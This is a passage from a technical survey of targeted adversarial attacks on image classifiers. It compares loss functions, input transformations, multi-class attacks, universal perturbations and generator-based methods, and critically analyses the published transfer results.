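| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.9 |

At *T* = 100, the gradient is about a hundredth the size of the logit loss's gradient, yet the two attacks transfer equally well. This is good evidence that gradient size doesn't in itself affect transfer.

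Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests the same. They removed the perturbation budget, started from random noise and left out momentum. If they used sign steps here, as in the rest of their work, the attack did not depend on the gradient's size. The logit loss still beat cross-entropy, 84.1% to 69.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 74.2% to 54.1% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

*S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient size with transfer across many ways of distorting the image during the attack. Stronger settings of a single method often gave both larger gradients and better transfer, but the correlation across methods was weak, so gradient size is a poor guide to which method will transfer better.

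Zhao and colleagues suggest that pushing down the strongest rivals is unnecessary and may get in the way of raising the target's logit. These rivals are often classes similar to the target. If the target is "malamute" and the main rival is "husky", the attack has to avoid features that both dogs share and rely on features that separate them on the surrogate. The separating features may differ between models more than the shared ones do. The best temperature from ResNet-50 is 5, not 100, so some pressure on rivals seems to help as long as it doesn't fall mainly on one class.

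Second-ranked targets are a partial exception, as cross-entropy did better than the logit loss on them in Zhao and colleagues' ranking experiment. When Weng and colleagues tried several temperatures on such targets, a moderate one again worked best, with transfer rates to DenseNet-121 of 81.2% at *T* = 1, 92.0% at *T* = 5 and 83.0% at *T* = 20.

### Where size still matters

Gradient size can affect the direction of the steps if the attacker adds up gradients without first dividing each by its size. With a decay factor of 1, meaning no decay, an early gradient of size 1 counts as much as ten later ones of size 0.1, so the later ones can hardly change the sign of the sum. Li and colleagues describe this problem, but the cross-entropy attack in which they observed it did include the division. When gradients contribute equally and there is no decay, the newest gradient is only one of twenty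 terms in the sum at step 20, so successive steps will be similar under any loss.

The algorithm they published for their own loss omits the division. Because their gradients grow, recent ones then count for more. Their comparison may therefore have changed both the loss and the way momentum accumulates, and some of the gain could come from the change in momentum.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that Po+Trip does poorly with many steps because its growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. By the formulas in their paper, growing gradients can't enlarge the steps, because the step size is fixed and the momentum sum uses normalised gradients. They also found that changing the step size made little difference to any of the three losses.

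Gradient size matters in an ensemble attack that adds the cross-entropy losses of separate surrogates, because a model that is already certain of the target class contributes almost nothing to the summed gradient. With the logit loss, each model's contribution keeps its full coefficient throughout the attack.

### Rounding errors

The argument from *M* assumed exact arithmetic. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. When the target leads by more than about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1. Standard software computes the target's part of the gradient as *p*ₜ − 1, which is then zero. The rivals' parts stay nonzero because very small numbers can be stored accurately. The next sign step is still full size, but it lowers the rivals without raising the target.

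This could produce something like the pattern Weng and colleagues saw, with the margin stuck and all the leading logits falling together. It would also help explain the effect of temperature, because with one main rival, the rounding begins at a lead of about 9 logits for *T* = 0.5 but only at about 87 for *T* = 5. However, Weng and colleagues give 10 as an example of a margin where the attack stalls. At that margin the rounding error in *p*ₜ − 1 is below 0.1%, so rounding can matter only for pictures with much larger margins.

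Carlini and Wagner's loss offers an indirect check. It raises the target's logit and lowers the highest logit among the other classes, which is the direction cross-entropy approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. This loss uses no softmax, so it avoids the rounding. Zhao and colleagues found it clearly worse than the logit loss, and an earlier version of their paper gave an average difference of 20% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The logit loss averages 48% over the three victims, so Carlini and Wagner's loss would average about 28% if they meant percentage points, or 39% if they meant a proportion. Cross-entropy averages 26% in their results, and *T* = 0.5 averages only 11% in Weng and colleagues' results.

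Transfer at *T* = 0.5 is far below that of both cross-entropy and Carlini and Wagner's loss, although one would expect it to fall between them if only direction mattered. Rounding is a plausible reason, but these figures come from different experiments, and transfer need not change smoothly with temperature.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study such errors directly, including those that arise after a targeted attack has succeeded. They build on an earlier loss that divides the logits by the gap between the top two in order to limit rounding errors. Weng and colleagues proposed the same formula as a way to widen the margin. Yu and colleagues replace the fixed scale with one they recompute at each step to keep the worst-case error small.

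They tested this loss on models trained to resist attacks, with full access to each model. On 14 of 15 such models for CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower with this loss than with cross-entropy. On the remaining model, it was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with this loss. Carlini and Wagner's loss gave nearly the same result (40.1%), so cross-entropy was clearly failing on that model.

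These tests do not measure transfer. They also can't separate the effect of rounding from that of direction, because dividing the logits both reduces rounding errors and changes the rivals' shares. A cleaner test would run the ordinary cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic, or maximise *M* directly. If transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 stayed near 43%, the direction would be the cause. If it rose towards 70%, rounding would account for most of the problem.

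### Random resizing and smoothing

Liu, Peng and colleagues compared the specialised losses with and without random distortion of the picture and found that the losses fail without it. The standard choice is random resizing and padding, known as DI (diverse inputs), which Sharma and colleagues used in the 2018 contest. Li and colleagues applied it at each step with a probability of 0.7.

Blurring the gradient is known as TI, for translation invariance. Averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the picture would stop the perturbation from depending on exact positions, but it would be slow. Blurring one gradient with a small kernel *W* is a cheap approximation. Added to the momentum attack, DI and TI change the running sum to

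$$g_{k+1} = \mu \, g_k + \frac{W * \nabla_x L(T_k(x_k), t)}{\lVert W * \nabla_x L(T_k(x_k), t) \rVert_1},$$

where *T*ₖ is the random resizing drawn at step *k* and the asterisk stands for blurring.

Zhao and colleagues tested momentum, blurring and random resizing separately with cross-entropy. Momentum and blurring barely improved targeted transfer, random resizing improved it a lot, and all three together worked best. They argue that resizing helps more than blurring because it changes at every step, which keeps the attack from fitting details of one view, while the blurring kernel stays fixed. Momentum steadies the direction of the updates but doesn't make it more accurate for other models.

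As a simplified example, suppose the gradient for one pixel value has a component of +1 that other models share and a component of −3 specific to the surrogate. The total is −2 at every step, so the running sum (−2, −4, −6 and so on) always has the wrong sign for the other models. Momentum can average out components that vary between steps, but it can't remove the surrogate's component, which is the same at every step.

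Now suppose that random resizing makes the peculiar part +3 or −3 with equal chance at each step. After *n* steps, the shared part adds up to *n*, while the peculiar part is typically about 3√*n*. After 10 steps the two are 10 and about 9.5, so the sign of their sum is still unreliable. After 100 steps they are 100 and about 30, and the sign is almost always right. This would help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw no real benefit from resizing at 10 steps but a large one at 100 and 1,000.

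Blurring is more useful against models trained to resist attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests on one such version of Inception-v3, the cross-entropy attack had a targeted transfer rate of 0.7% with random resizing and 13.7% with blurred gradients. Against the same kind of model, replacing cross-entropy with Po+Trip raised these rates only to 1.2% and 18.1%.

### When more steps stop helping

Extra steps can also fit the example more closely to the surrogate. Liu, Peng and colleagues tracked an attack that used momentum and blurring but no random transformation. The surrogate's confidence in the target class quickly approached 1, while the victim models' confidence remained much lower.

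They also measured how similarly the surrogate and the victims represented the attacked pictures. For each of 1,000 pictures, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours in the surrogate's features were also among its 100 nearest in a victim's features. Models trained on similar data usually share a fair number of neighbours. The plain attack quickly reduced this overlap, and random transformations preserved more of it. They think the plain attack moves the picture into a region where the surrogate's features no longer resemble other models' features, so further progress on the surrogate helps little against those models.

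Even with random resizing, some results in Weng and colleagues' tables look like mild overfitting. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and *T* = 5, the targeted transfer rate to the closely related VGG-16 rose from 90.0% to 90.5% between 100 and 300 steps, while the rate to DenseNet-121 fell from 11.7% to 10.6%. A one-point drop could be chance, but combining the angle remedy with *T* = 10 gave a similar pattern, with the rate rising from 92.4% to 92.6% for VGG-16 and falling from 11.1% to 10.0% for DenseNet-121.

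The useful number of steps therefore depends on the surrogate and on how much the transformation varies the picture. Liu, Peng and colleagues ran their own attacks for 900 steps because those attacks use a more varied transformation, built around random scaling. They found that strong transformations gained a lot from the extra steps. They think scaling works well because most vision models are trained on randomly rescaled pictures, so patterns that still work on the surrogate after rescaling are likely to work on other models too.

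## Attacks that optimise over several classes at once

The logit loss raises the target class's logit and ignores the other classes. Other attacks use several classes, either by targeting one after another or by combining their gradients in a single step. Some of these attacks are meant for testing a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, and others are meant to transfer to other models. An improvement in the first kind may not help transfer at all, because simple attacks already fool an undefended surrogate nearly every time.

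### One wrong class after another

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, wanted a better test for models trained to resist attacks. Such tests report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has searched for a perturbation within the budget. If the search misses an error, the model looks more robust than it is. ("Surrogate loss" in the title means a smooth function that stands in for the number of errors. It has nothing to do with surrogate models.)

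A common loss for these tests is the margin between the true class *y* and its strongest rival, which the attacker tries to raise:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{j \neq y} z_j.$$

Gowal and colleagues replace the strongest rival with one chosen wrong class *t*,

$$L_t = -z_y + z_t,$$

and change *t* at every restart. Their attack, MultiTargeted, works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class *t*.
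2. Start from a random point within the budget.
3. Take a fixed number of steps that raise *L*ₜ, returning to the budget after each one.
4. Stop if the model gives any wrong class, whether or not it is *t*.
5. Otherwise choose the next wrong class and start again from a new random point.

MultiTargeted is therefore an untargeted attack that uses target classes only to organise the search. On ImageNet, where 999 restarts per image would be slow, the attacker can limit the search to the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

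A made-up case with one input value, modelled on an example in the paper, shows how a fixed loss can miss a class within reach. The attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes trail the true class, class 0, as follows:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.2\,\delta.$$

Class 1 never causes an error, since its score is still 0.2 below the correct class at δ = 1. Class 2 does cause one at δ = −1, where it scores 0.2 above the correct class. For positive δ, however, class 1 scores higher than class 2, so an attack on the margin that starts there moves to δ = 1 and gets stuck. Half of all random starts fail this way, so two starts find the error only 75% of the time. MultiTargeted runs one restart per class, and the restart for class 2 reaches δ = −1 from any starting point.

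The same reasoning holds for any linear model. Each logit difference increases at a constant rate in one direction, so gradient steps reach its maximum within the budget from any starting point. The margin is the largest of these differences and can have several local maxima. Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear model MultiTargeted always finds an error if one exists, given one restart for each wrong class. In their simulation of a million random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.16% of the possible errors, and 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach.

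Deep networks trained to resist attacks are often nearly linear around ordinary images. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Both attacks used the same number of gradient computations.

| Defended model | Budget | PGD with one loss | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21 | 88.43 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51 | 44.05 |
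| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70 | 53.07 |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted caused 46 and 63 more errors than ordinary PGD on the 10,000 test images. These gains are small, but PGD already had 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each, and by then more random starts were finding very few new errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MultiTargeted did slightly worse than PGD. The MNIST model is much less linear near its images, so extra random starts with one loss helped more than changing the target class.

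Gowal and colleagues also ran MultiTargeted on three defended ImageNet models, where targeting the two highest-ranked wrong classes was enough to beat PGD. Under PGD, a ResNet-152 with extra denoising layers looked more robust than the version without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

### AutoAttack and alternating losses

AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks for testing defended models. As Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe it, three of its four attacks use gradients. One raises the cross-entropy loss. Another uses the difference of logits ratio,

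$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. This is the margin loss divided by a gap between logits, so a model can't disturb the attack merely by multiplying all its logits by ten. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. AutoAttack's standard version runs the logits-ratio attack and FAB in targeted form, aiming at one wrong class at a time much as MultiTargeted does.

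Antoniou and colleagues switch between loss functions within a single run. They argue that no loss is best for every model. Cross-entropy, for example, gives no gradient when the model puts all its probability on the true class. With 100 steps and no restarts, alternating losses beat PGD with a single loss on all 25 defended models they tried (15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet). They think switching makes the search visit more distant points. Since the losses weigh rival classes differently, switching also changes which classes determine the attack's direction.

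These gains are not evidence about transfer. A second restart helps only on images where the first one failed, and the first rarely fails against an undefended surrogate, so MultiTargeted would usually stop at the first class it tried. An attacker could run the attack on all 999 wrong classes and keep every result, but finding one that fools the victim model would require querying it, and transfer tests normally allow one attempt per image.

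### Adding random classes to each step

VA-I-FGSM uses several classes in every step and is designed to produce adversarial examples that transfer. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Virtual Step and Auxiliary Gradients* after finding that untargeted I-FGSM behaves almost exactly like a targeted attack on the most likely wrong class. They guessed that a victim model is more likely to err if the surrogate's final wrong class is far from the true one and if the image passes through several wrong classes on the way.

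Their update adds the signs of several gradients,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)) - \alpha \sum_{a \in A_k} \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, a)),$$

where *A*ₖ is a handful of wrong classes drawn at random for each step. The first sign moves the picture away from the true class, and the others move it towards the auxiliary classes. With three auxiliary classes, which was their usual setting, every pixel value gets four votes. If all four agree, it moves by 4α, about 7/255. If they split evenly, it stays where it is. The attacker clips the picture only after the last of 20 steps, so a value can wander well outside the budget before it is cut back to 16/255.

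The cross-entropy formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the effect. Without the sign function, the update with *n* auxiliary classes would follow

$$-\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{a \in A_k} \nabla_x z_a - (n-1) \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k.$$

With one auxiliary class, the last term disappears and the loss is the same as MultiTargeted's, except that the target changes at every step. With three, the last term lowers the logits of the classes to which the surrogate currently assigns the highest probabilities. Once the surrogate classifies a husky picture as "malamute", the update lowers the malamute logit too, which should keep the picture from staying in the nearest wrong class. This describes VA-I-FGSM's update direction only approximately, because the attack takes the signs of the gradients before adding them.

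In tests by Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, success on the surrogate Inception-v3 rose only from 97.3% to 99.9%, but untargeted transfer to Xception, another convolutional network, rose from 13.8% to 41.6%. The comparison favours the new method because Zhang, Kuang and colleagues chose the step size and the number of auxiliary classes by checking transfer to three models that also appear in the results, and because the attack computes four gradients per step where I-FGSM computes one. They also did not compare it with momentum.

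The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes that comparison. All the attacks in the table are untargeted and use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figures are percentages of examples misclassified, averaged here over groups of victim models. The last column instead gives the published average over the surrogate and all 12 victims.

| Attack | Surrogate | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 victims | Published average |
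|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4 | 42.1 | 13.8 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 38.3 |

Single-step FGSM does better than VA-I-FGSM on average across the 12 victims, and on each of the seven that have no defence. The published averages put VA-I-FGSM ahead only because they include the surrogate. VA-I-FGSM improves on I-FGSM by about 13 percentage points on convolutional networks and 1.5 on transformers. Momentum gives a larger improvement in every group and needs no extra gradients.

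Some of VA-I-FGSM's gain over I-FGSM may come from longer perturbations rather than from its use of several classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found that I-FGSM transfers better with larger steps or more of them, and that transfer correlates with the length of the perturbation. With twenty steps of ε/20, I-FGSM uses the full budget at a pixel only if every step changes that pixel in the same direction. VA-I-FGSM takes larger steps and lets them add up before clipping, so its perturbations are probably longer.

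Zhang, Kuang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, in a version of their attack that blurs the gradients, and found that neither was enough alone. At the usual step size, adding up to four auxiliary classes clearly improved transfer. But the sum of five gradient signs can move a pixel value five times as far as one sign, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the classes from that of the step size. Replacing the auxiliary gradients with random signs would be a simple control.

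Foolmix, another attack in the benchmark, also blends gradients for random labels, but it mixes random blocks of pixels into the picture as well. It averages 49.2% on the 12 victims, compared with 48.8% for VMI-FGSM, which needs only the true class and corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby pictures. Foolmix's result could therefore come entirely from varying the picture.

All these results are for untargeted attacks, and Zhang, Kuang and colleagues left targeted attacks for later work. Waseda and colleagues' N-targeted attack combines several target classes, but it assigns one to each model and uses the gradients of all the models.

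### How far an attack moves a class in the ranking

Adding every class equally gives a simpler loss. Zhang, Benz and colleagues subtract the average cross-entropy over all *K* classes from the cross-entropy for the true class, and the logarithms cancel:

$$J(x, y) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(x, k) = -z_y + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

They call this relative cross-entropy, or RCE. An untargeted attacker raises it. For a targeted attack, *t* replaces *y* and the attacker lowers it.

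They illustrate the difference with three classes whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first class is the true one. Carlini and Wagner's loss changes the logits in the direction (−1, 1, 0), which raises only the second class, the closest wrong one. Cross-entropy gives about (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), which raises the second class more than the third. RCE gives (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which raises both wrong classes equally.

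RCE formally includes a thousand classes but hardly uses more than one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that a network's logits nearly always add up to about zero, for both ordinary and adversarial images. The average in the formula is therefore almost constant, and the targeted version of RCE is nearly the logit loss. Zhang, Benz and colleagues report targeted transfer comparable to that of Zhao and colleagues.

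They also propose a finer measure of attack strength than counting successes, which is the rank of the true class (or, in a targeted attack, the target class) after the attack. On ImageNet, the best possible result is 1,000 for an untargeted attack, with the true class ranked last, and 1 for a targeted attack.

The next table is for untargeted I-FGSM with 20 steps of 4/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each cell gives the true class's mean position, followed by the percentage of pictures misclassified.

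| Loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 390 / 100 | 14.8 / 76.5 | 18.6 / 74.3 | 5.5 / 34.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 / 100 | 34.2 / 75.4 | 40.9 / 76.4 | 7.5 / 34.8 |
| RCE | 1,000 / 100 | 72.1 / 75.8 | 80.9 / 78.5 | 13.4 / 36.8 |

RCE pushes the true class to the bottom of the surrogate's ranking, and lower in every victim's ranking than the other losses do. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks transfer better, contrary to a common belief. This holds for the true class's rank, but the percentage of images misclassified barely depends on the loss, so an attacker who only wants any misclassification gains very little from RCE.

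The choice matters much more for targeted attacks. The targeted attack took 200 steps and used momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients. Each cell gives the target's mean position and the targeted success rate in per cent.

| Loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 / 100 | 22.2 / 38.2 | 45.6 / 26.5 | 246 / 3.4 |
| Po+Trip | 1.00 / 100 | 13.8 / 55.3 | 40.3 / 37.2 | 215 / 6.7 |
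| RCE | 1.01 / 98.9 | 4.5 / 70.2 | 7.8 / 59.8 | 157 / 9.3 |

RCE has the lowest success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but the highest on every victim, so someone testing only on ResNet-50 would have chosen a loss that transfers less well.

The mean position also reflects partial transfer. Plain I-FGSM with cross-entropy reaches the target on DenseNet-121 for only 0.5% of pictures, yet the target's mean position is 321, compared with about 500 for a class picked at random. The perturbation therefore moves the target up the victim's ranking, but rarely to the top. However, a few pictures whose target stays near the bottom can outweigh many near misses in the mean.

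RCE has less of an advantage when there are fewer classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran a targeted momentum attack from ResNet-50 to ResNet-20 on two small-image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the success rate rose from 93.4% with cross-entropy to 94.6% with RCE. On CIFAR-100, it nearly doubled, from 11.4% to 22.2%. Cross-entropy left little room for improvement on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the smaller gain there.

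### When pushing rivals down helps

Weng and colleagues improved transfer from ResNet-50 by widening the margin over rival classes. But Carlini and Wagner's loss, which pushes down only the strongest rival, did worse than the logit loss in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

A made-up example shows how pushing a rival down can help on one victim and hurt on another. Let *a* be the amount of a feature that the target and a rival class share, such as a dog's fur, and *b* the amount of a feature that separates them on the surrogate. The attacker starts at (0, 0) and can move a distance of 3. The logits are

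- surrogate: true class 3, target 2*a* + *b*, rival 2*a* − *b*,
- victim A: true class 5.3, target 2*a* + 0.2*b*, rival 2*a* − 0.2*b*,
- victim B: true class 4, target 2*a* + *b*, rival 2*a* − *b* + 3.

Victim A makes little use of the separating feature. Victim B uses it as the surrogate does but is biased towards the rival from the start. An attacker who maximises the target's logit on the surrogate ends at about (2.68, 1.34). One who maximises the target's lead over the strongest other class ends at (2.4, 1.8), with less of the shared feature and more of the separating one. The table lists the logits in the order true class, target, rival.

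| Attacker maximises | Surrogate | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | (3, 6.71, 4.02): target | (5.3, 5.63, 5.10): target | (4, 6.71, 7.02): rival |
| Target's lead | (3, 6.60, 3.00): target | (5.3, 5.16, 4.44): true class | (4, 6.60, 6.00): target |

Both attacks succeed on the surrogate. The attack that suppresses the rival class does better on victim B, where the rival could outscore the target and the feature separating the two affects the model's output. On victim A, this attack puts part of its perturbation budget into a feature that the model hardly uses, and the target's score never exceeds that of the true class.

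An attacker who can't see the victim doesn't know which case applies, except in part for the true class. If the victim classifies the original picture correctly, the true class is certain to be a strong rival in the victim too, which fits cross-entropy's lead on second-ranked targets. Among the other classes, the surrogate and the victim may rank different rivals highest, so pushing mildly on several of them, as at a moderate temperature, is safer than pushing hard on one.

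An experiment could test the explanation by comparing two versions of the logit loss, each with one added term. In the first, the term lowers the true class's logit. In the second, it lowers the logit of the strongest rival other than the true class. If the explanation is right, the first version's adversarial examples should transfer better to most victim models, even if the second version gives a wider margin on the surrogate.

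## One perturbation or one generator used for many classes

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker can avoid this by adding one fixed perturbation to many images, or by training a network that outputs a perturbation for any image. Either way, the perturbation may not lead to the same wrong class on a new image or model.

### Universal perturbations and dominant labels

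Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation *v* that changes a model's answer on most images. With *f* the model and *r* the success rate the attacker wants, *v* has to satisfy

$$\lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P_x\big[\, f(x + v) \neq f(x) \,\big] \ge r.$$

Their algorithm builds *v* up from many small corrections:

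1. Start with *v* = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image and add *v*. If the model's answer has changed, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Add it to *v*, and clip *v* to the budget.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until *v* changes the answer on a large enough share of the images.

With a budget of 10, the perturbation computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images changed the predicted class on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's prediction on more than 30% of new images.

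The perturbations also worked on other networks, where they changed between 39% and 74% of the answers across the 30 pairs of different networks, with an average of 52%. Those made on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the answers on every other network, and those made on GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%.

The algorithm has no target class, but the errors it caused were concentrated in a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each original class to the wrong class that most of its perturbed images received. The graph split into separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single class. They call these classes dominant labels and suggest that the classes receive many errors because they occupy large regions of the space of images.

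A linear model suggests another possible reason. If each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights *w*ⱼ for class *j*, then

$$z_j(x + v) = z_j(x) + w_j \cdot v,$$

so *v* adds the same amount to a given logit on every image. Suppose it adds 8 to the logit for one class, 3 to that for another and nothing to the rest. The first class then wins on every image where it started less than 8 behind the leader, unless the second class started more than 5 ahead of it. In a deep network the amounts vary from image to image, which would leave room for several dominant labels.

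If large regions are the cause, different universal perturbations for one model should have much the same dominant labels, whereas on the linear account each perturbation could have its own. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five nearly perpendicular perturbations for GoogLeNet, and comparing the dominant labels of these five would be a good test of the two explanations. The graph in their paper covers only one model, so it does not show whether a second model has the same dominant labels.

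"Universal adversarial perturbations" gives better evidence for why one perturbation works on many images. It computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, and found that these perturbations lay mostly in a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed the network's answer on about 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an entirely random perturbation of the same length.

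### One perturbation for each original class

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) makes a separate perturbation for each original class, so all husky pictures get one pattern and all teapot pictures get another. The attacker has to know the true class but needs no images or iterations.

The method replaces the network with a linear one that has the same weights, by removing the activation functions and averaging where the network would take a maximum. Each logit of the linear network has a constant gradient, *u*ⱼ. For images of class *y*, with *K* classes in all, the perturbation is

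$$v_y = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big( \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq y} u_j - u_y \Big).$$

It lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of the other logits. The expression in brackets is, up to a positive factor, the gradient of the relative cross-entropy that Zhang, Benz and colleagues later proposed, so this is a single step of their attack on a simplified network.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255, these perturbations fooled the networks they were made from 34% to 52% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. They did about as well on other networks. Those made from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 33.8% of the time and each of the other four networks more often, up to 48.1% for VGG-16. The success rate seems to depend at least as much on the network under attack as on the one whose weights were used to make the perturbation.

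Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification reduced the success rate on VGG-16. A single step towards the nearest wrong class, computed separately for each image, succeeded 99.4% of the time. Aiming at the average of all the wrong classes lowered this only to 96.2%. Using the linear network, which makes the perturbation the same for every image of a class, lowered it to 46.0%.

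Fooling rates varied widely around the average, depending on the original class. On VGG-16, 77 classes had a fooling rate below 20% and 37 had one above 80%. Gupta and colleagues do not name the resistant classes. A class's rate on VGG-16 differed from its rate on ResNet-18 by only 11 percentage points on average, which they take as evidence that some classes are inherently harder to misclassify. With 50 test images per class, sampling error may account for part of that difference.

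Some of these classes may be easy to disturb by any means, so class-by-class rates for random noise would be a useful control. The results also measure how hard it is to move an image out of its original class, which does not necessarily determine how hard that class is to reach as a target.

### One perturbation for each target class

A targeted universal perturbation has to make a model classify images from every other class as one chosen class. Zhao and colleagues made each of theirs in 300 steps, starting from a plain grey image. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets.

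| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Zhao and colleagues list one model for each result and no separate victim model, so these are very probably success rates on the surrogate, not transfer rates. The logit loss helps a great deal here too. A grey image contains no object for the attack to build on, so a perturbation made from one that succeeds on photographs must itself contain patterns the model associates with the target. Zhao and colleagues see this as some support for an earlier claim that the perturbation supplies the dominant features and the photograph acts like noise.

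VGG-16 has by far the highest rate in the table, but it was a poor surrogate for ordinary targeted attacks, with a 13.2% transfer rate to DenseNet-121 under the same loss. So a perturbation that works across images may not work across models.

*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) tests transfer directly. It compares UAE, an earlier method for making targeted universal perturbations, with the paper's own generator, which adapts the perturbation to each image. The target was always "sea lion" and the perturbation budget was 10. The figures are percentages of 50,000 images.

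| Made on | Tested on | Universal: answer changed | Universal: "sea lion" | Generator: "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0 | 13.7 | 38.6 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 82.6 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1 | 1.6 | 29.8 |

The perturbation made on VGG-16 was very effective at getting VGG-16 to label different images "sea lion", but this did not transfer to ResNet-152. It changed more than a third of ResNet-152's predictions, but only about five in 50,000 changed to "sea lion", fewer than the 50 or so expected from random guessing. This result covers one target class at a smaller perturbation budget than usual, so other classes may transfer better. Adapting the perturbation to each image greatly improved transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 but barely improved it from VGG-16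 to ResNet-152.

### A generator for each target class

A generator is a network that takes an image and outputs either a perturbation or an altered image, which the attacker limits to the perturbation budget. During training, the generator alters many images, the surrogate classifies them, and the attacker adjusts the generator's weights to lower a loss while keeping the surrogate's weights fixed. After training, the generator produces each new adversarial example in a single pass.

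Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train one generator per target class. Their method, TTP, uses 50,000 varied source images and 1,300 images of the target class. If *p* is the surrogate's list of class probabilities for an altered source image and *q* its list for a real image of the target class, the main loss is

$$\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j} + \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

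This loss is zero only when the two lists of class probabilities are identical. Cross-entropy is lowest when the target has all the probability, whereas this loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If real malamute pictures usually get some probability for "husky", the altered pictures should too. This puts less pressure on the attack to avoid features that the two dogs share, which may be one reason it transfers well.

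A second term applies the same loss to rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the source images. A third compares the similarities within a batch of altered images with those within a batch of target images.

Naseer and colleagues tested ten target classes, each on 49,950 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows targeted transfer rates in per cent. GAP is an earlier generator trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

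| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
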